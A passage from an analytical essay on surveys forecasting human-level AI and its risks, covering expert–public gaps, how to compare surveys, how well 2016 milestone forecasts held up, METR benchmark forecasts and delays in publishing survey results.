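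A LEAP report author replied to Bouchard that the experiment reveals a problem with measuring very low probabilities, which is separate from the general effect of wording. That seems right, so the same problem can't affect the finding that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million should be treated as what the public believes, and no one has run the same test on AI researchers in ESPAI.

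### Experts and the public

Survey-makers can use words instead of numbers, though words have their own problems. In Michie's 1972 survey, about half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible" and most of the others called it "substantial". In September 2026, the polling company Public First asked 2,100 US adults about the risk of AI destroying humanity. According to Kommersant's *Politico: 63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса*, a Russian report on the poll, 17% thought it would almost certainly happen, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

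People can mean different probabilities by "moderate", so the public isn't necessarily more frightened than AI researchers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and considers that absurdly high. Someone else who put the chance at 10% might have ticked "moderate" or a lower category.

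Comparisons are more useful when both groups answer the same question. Portfolio reports a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of US adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The 39-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The other 83% of US adults include people who expected a mixed effect or didn't know, as well as those who expected harm.

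The public's pessimism doesn't seem to come from a greater fear of extinction. In the institute's earlier survey, college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give 3% for the AI experts in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament and 0.38% for its superforecasters. Ordinary people may be thinking more about jobs, fraud and fake videos, which could easily make the next twenty years worse without threatening human survival. Pew's question also covers only those twenty years, so an AI researcher can expect them to go well and still worry about what comes afterwards.

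The gap between the tournament's two groups of forecasters is also large, with the AI experts giving a risk about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters discussed the threats for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. This counts against the idea that superforecasters give low figures only because they haven't heard the experts' case, though it doesn't show which side is right.

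Researchers' answers differ again when they are asked what worries them. In the 2024 ESPAI, 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. For two scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents can be concerned about a scenario because they think it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the answers don't show which.

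Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which is probably the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, judging by its size. Answering in their own words, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with a median risk estimate of 10%, because a researcher can consider a risk substantial and still worry more about something else. But the result does show that researchers who give extinction a substantial probability when asked don't necessarily think about it the rest of the time.

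### Whether an early arrival looks worse

The surveys show no consistent link between how soon a group expects HLMI and how good it expects the outcome to be. People who expect HLMI soon might fear it more because there would be less time to prepare, or they might be enthusiasts who look forward to it. Müller and Bostrom's AGI group gave the earliest date and the highest probability of catastrophe, but also a fairly high probability of an extremely good outcome. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier and gave higher extinction risks. The US public in 2025 and 2026 seems to show the opposite pattern. Public respondents in LEAP expected less progress than its experts in 71% of forecasts, according to Portfolio, and those in Pew's survey were much less hopeful than its experts.

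Changes over time don't show a clear link between expected timing and expected outcomes either. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell. A year later the date moved earlier again, but the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment rose slightly.

AI Impacts has asked researchers more directly about speed by having them choose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

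| Preferred rate | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 39% | 34% |

The researchers are close to evenly divided, so they do not agree that an earlier arrival would be worse. The only clear change is that the share wanting "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%.

A difficulty with the standard outcome question is that it assumes HLMI will exist without saying when. Each respondent has to average over their own forecast of the date. Suppose Ines and Jon both think there is a 30% chance of catastrophe if HLMI arrives within 20 years and a 5% chance if it arrives later. Ines gives it a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, and Jon gives it 20%. Their overall risks are:

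Ines: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

Jon: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

They agree completely about how dangerous an early or a late arrival would be, but a survey would record Ines as more pessimistic. AI Impacts could separate disagreement about timing from disagreement about danger by asking half of its respondents to assume that HLMI arrives in ten years and the other half to assume fifty.

A simpler check needs no new survey, because Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online. Anyone can test whether the people who gave early dates in 2023 also gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. Because these people answered the same questions in the same month, comparing them would be much better evidence than comparing Greek academics with conference-goers in Oxford.

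## Comparing surveys and checking them against events

Bainbridge's contributors gave 2085 for a machine equivalent to the human brain, and the researchers who answered AI Impacts in December 2024 gave 2042 for HLMI. Few of Bainbridge's contributors worked in AI, but a reader needs to account for the other differences between the surveys before attributing the 43-year gap to that one. The following steps work for any pair of surveys.

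1. Turn each date into a number of years from when people answered, and note how much time passed between the surveys.
2. Match the event. If one survey has two questions that could fit, make the comparison with both.
3. Match the respondent pool, or find a subgroup that both survey-makers reached.
4. Match the answer format and the method of combining the answers.
5. Attribute to a cause only the difference that remains, and only if a single cause remains.

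Bainbridge's contributors predicted a wait of about 80 years, and the 2024 respondents predicted 18. The second wait is 62 years shorter, but 19 of those years passed between the surveys, so only the other 43 can reflect a difference of opinion. Comparing the waits is still useful because it shows when people always give the same one. A group that said "twenty years" in 2005 and again in 2024 would have moved its date from 2025 to 2044 without feeling that it had changed its mind.

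The second step is already difficult because the 2024 survey has two questions that could stand in for brain equivalence, and neither mentions a brain. The date moved 43 years earlier if HLMI is the match, but 13 years later, from 2085 to 2098, if FAOL is. Without knowing which event Bainbridge's contributors had in mind, a reader can't tell whether the newer respondents expect it sooner.

The other steps don't rescue the comparison, as the table shows.

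| | 2005 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Years ahead | About 80 | 18 |
| Event | Machines functionally equivalent to the brain | Machines better and cheaper at every task |
| Pool | Contributors to books on converging technologies | Authors at six leading AI venues |
| Answer | One date, with no probability | Three pairs of a year and a probability |
| Method of combining | Middle answer | Average of fitted curves |

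Bainbridge published no separate figure for any AI researchers among his 26 respondents, and AI Impacts didn't survey nanotechnologists, so the surveys have no shared subgroup to compare. Their formats also differ, and in the 2023 ESPAI a change of format alone doubled the expected wait for HLMI. The choice of respondents might therefore account for all of the 43-year gap, none of it, or even more than 43 years if the other differences pushed the dates closer together.

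Even a good match can mislead at the fourth step. Walsh's AI researchers gave a median of 2061 for HLMI. The aggregate forecast from the 2016 ESPAI was also 2061, but that date comes from averaging curves, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* uses 2057 for the comparison with Walsh. The four-year gap makes little difference here, but a range such as Adamczewski's 2048 to 2103 can't be compared with a single date from another survey.

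The 2016 ESPAI, which gave 2061, helps a little by splitting the 43-year difference into 24 years (from 2085 to 2061) and 19 years (from 2061 to 2042). The 19-year shift occurred within one series of surveys that asked almost the same question. The 24-year difference still combines the effects of different respondents, wording and format with eleven years of AI research. The effect of the respondents alone could be larger than 24 years, because nobody knows what AI researchers would have said in 2005, and they might have given an earlier date than those surveyed in 2016.

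The Cybernews poll of October 2026 had a middle answer of three to five years, which also can't be compared directly with the 18 years of December 2024 because the event, the respondents and the format were all different. Answers varied greatly with the event even within the poll. Almost a quarter of respondents thought AGI already exists, but Playtech reports that only 5.9% thought the same of artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that would considerably surpass the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Another 12.7% put superintelligence more than 25 years away.

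### The same question four times

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison over time is AI Impacts' own series, because AI Impacts has kept almost all the questions identical.

| Round | When people answered | 50% year for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May and June 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

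The two dates for the 2022 survey probably differ because of rounding. Portfolio gives 2059. Grace and colleagues give 2060, but they also describe the wait as 37 years, which would end in 2059 if counted from 2022. People answered in the middle of the year. A wait of, say, 37.3 years from July 2022 would end in late 2059, so the wait would round down to 37 years and the date would round up to 2060. Neither source explains the difference.

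The forecast date for human-level AI hardly changed in the six years to 2022. It then became about 13 years earlier over the next fourteen months, and another five years earlier over the fourteen months after that. Grace and colleagues tested the 13-year shift among people who had answered fixed-probabilities questions, using a method that trims the most extreme answers. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = .0001).

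The 13-year change could still have come from the move from two venues to six in 2023. To check, Grace and colleagues compared the 58% of respondents who had published at one of the two original venues with the full sample, and found very similar opinions. This test is weaker than it sounds because those people make up most of the full sample. If the other respondents' probabilities had been ten points higher, the full average would have been only about four points above the original group's. But respondents from the old and new venues also had similar opinions, so the wider pool is a poor explanation for the change.

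The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024, so the people who reply may have changed even where the pool of people invited hasn't. The horizons in the fixed-years questions may also have changed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes horizons of 10, 25 and 50 years, whereas the 2023 question on HLMI used 10, 20 and 40. Neither change seems likely to have moved the forecast date by more than a few years.

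That leaves a real change of opinion as the best explanation, and the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 is the obvious candidate for the cause. But two widely signed letters about the dangers of AI also appeared around the same time, and a survey can't separate the effect of what researchers learned about the technology from the influence of the mood around them.

The year by which the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance moved less consistently than the 50% year. It was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. The 2022 survey therefore made an early arrival look less likely than the 2016 survey had, even though its 50% year was slightly earlier.

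The recent trend toward earlier dates doesn't mean that the next survey must give a date in the 2030s. A researcher who knew they would expect HLMI sooner next year should already expect it sooner now. Repeated shifts in one direction could mean that people are slow to take in news, or that the news surprised them twice, but two large shifts are too few to show which.

### Milestones that have come due

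The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* suggested that these could later show how reliable the forecasters were. Respondents answered in May and June 2016, so the ten-year forecast period ended in mid-2026.

AI Impacts has not kept an official record of which milestones AI has reached. Grace and colleagues asked about the old milestones again in 2022 and 2023, including any they thought AI had already reached. The table therefore relies on well-known results, and some of its verdicts are arguable.

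| Milestone | 50% date given in 2016 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Start of 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | About on time, though not in that tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Start of 2022 | No robot could do it by then | Late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of human players in 2019 | Unclear |
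| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | Start of 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in an advanced US history exam in 2023 | About three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 | About 24 years early |

Pluribus, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, played many separate hands rather than a tournament with thousands of entrants. DeepMind's AlphaStar was clearly better than almost everyone at StarCraft II, a fast strategy game, but that doesn't establish it would beat the very best players half the time. The verdict on essay writing rests on an exam in which essays were only some of the questions. The original wording also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, and in 2016 nobody would have read that as a test for machine authorship.

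The Putnam result is the most striking. The competition is for university students in North America, and the highest human score on that exam was 90. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported the result itself, on problems that were already public, and gave its system a great deal of computing time. Even after allowing generously for these caveats, the 2050 forecast was much too late. Grace and colleagues mention an earlier sign of how fast AI was improving at mathematics. In April 2024 the AI Index, an annual report on AI progress, still described AI as worse than people at competition-level mathematics. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

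A list of surprises like this is biased towards milestones that arrived early. In late 2026, a milestone forecast for 2050 has either arrived early or is still pending, and people write articles about the early ones. The same bias affects checks of the 2023 survey, whose respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to do tasks such as coding a payment-processing site from scratch and fine-tuning a language model. Anyone who scores these forecasts today can find only the cases where the researchers were too cautious, because overly hopeful forecasts can't be identified until their dates pass.

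A fairer test includes every milestone with a 50% date within the ten years, whether or not AI has reached it. There were 20 of these in 2016. If the forecasts were well calibrated, AI should have reached at least ten of them by mid-2026, because each had at least an even chance. About nine are language or coding tasks, such as transcribing speech, answering factual questions and writing simple Python programs, and current systems do most of these routinely. With a few of the games included, the total is probably a little above ten. The researchers therefore look reasonably calibrated on the near milestones, and perhaps slightly too cautious.

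But the twenty forecasts are closer to a handful of independent tests, mainly of robots, games and language models, than to twenty separate successes. Large language models accomplished most of the language tasks within a few years. If that technology had stalled, the researchers would have been wrong about nearly all of those tasks.

Changes in forecasts are a poor substitute for checking them against events. Grace and colleagues compared researchers' forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that the dates had moved later for 15. Some of this shift is an artefact, which makes it weaker evidence that the 2016 respondents were far too optimistic about the short term. People answering in October 2023 could only give dates from then on, even for something AI did in 2019. The 2016 date for poker was the start of 2020, so the newer date had to be later whatever respondents believed.

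### Forecasts of a benchmark

Some of LEAP's forecasts can be checked sooner, because its panel also predicts scores that will be known within months. One question uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the highest figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

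The same people had forecast when the figure would reach eight hours, which makes it possible to check their answers against each other. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes about 1.2 doublings. With 255 days to the end of the year, that is one doubling every seven months or so. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings from the same starting point:

log₂(8 / 1.5) ≈ 2.4, and 2.4 × 7.1 months ≈ 17 months

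At the pace implied by the experts' short-term forecasts, AI would therefore reach eight hours in September 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The public's short-term forecasts imply the end of 2027, though the public's median answer was 2037. Superforecasters, who said 2028, were the most consistent group.

These are medians of separate questions, so perhaps no individual gave that pair of answers. The experts may also have expected progress to slow after 2026, and they may be right. But the ten-year gap between the public's two answers is hard to explain as a considered view about a slowdown. More likely, people extend a trend when the deadline is a few months away and pick a round year when it is further away.

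On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, so people who answered late could have started from a different figure than those who answered early. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which agrees with the Putnam result.

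### From near misses to human-level AI

Even if researchers' forecasts for mathematics and software are too late, the 2016 milestones show why a reader can't correct their HLMI date by moving it earlier by the same proportion.

GPT-4's exam result came about 71% of the way through the time researchers had expected the essay milestone to take. If HLMI also took 71% of its forecast 45 years, it would arrive in about 2048. The Putnam milestone took 28% of its forecast time, which would put HLMI in about 2029. Robots were still too slow at laundry at the end of 2024, so that milestone had taken at least 1.5 times its forecast time, which would put HLMI after 2080. All three corrections use forecasts from the same respondents in the same survey, and the corrected date depends entirely on which milestone is used.

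The deeper trouble is in the definition. HLMI requires every task, so it arrives with the last one. If *Tᵢ* is the year in which machines can do task *i*, then:

*T*(HLMI) = max(*T₁*, *T₂*, …, *Tₙ*)

The date of HLMI depends only on the slowest task. AI could master a thousand tasks twenty years earlier than forecast, and HLMI would still come late if researchers had been too optimistic about one other task. Milestones cover tasks that somebody thought to list and benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to score, so the last task AI masters may well be in neither group.

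The early milestones could still be evidence for an early HLMI, because tasks aren't independent. A system that does mathematics and software far sooner than expected might speed up the research needed for everything else, including robotics. I think most people would accept some version of this argument, but its strength depends on how much AI research can speed up progress on the slowest tasks, which a list of met milestones doesn't show.

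### Answers older than the models

Researchers gave the answers behind the 2042 date in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't release the results until September 2026, 21 months later. Its October 2025 FAQ had listed the round as "results coming soon!" None of the respondents had seen any model released in 2025 or 2026, including Mythos. The largest change in the series, a 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, took fourteen months, so opinion had time to move again before the results were published.

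Readers who copy the number of years from an old news report introduce a further error. Portfolio's "18 years" was correct in December 2024, but in October 2026 the forecast date is only about 16 years away.

Journal dates make the delay even harder to see. Grace and colleagues collected the 2023 answers in October of that year and posted a preprint by the end of January 2024, but the journal version is dated October 2025. Citing it as a 2025 paper makes two-year-old opinions look current. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review written in early 2026 by the US research organisation RAND, cites it this way and gives 2047 as the median from the most recent large survey. It was the most recent large survey to have been published, but the answers that produced the 2042 figure had existed for over a year.

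RAND's review is a useful guide to the literature, but language models drafted much of it, so its figures need checking against the original papers.

Forecasting sites don't have this delay, because their users can change a forecast on any day. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast on one of them, Metaculus, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus users are a different group forecasting a different event, so 2031 can't replace 2042. But an eight-year shift on a question about general AI is a reason to suspect that AI researchers would also have given an earlier date by the time their 2024 answers were published.
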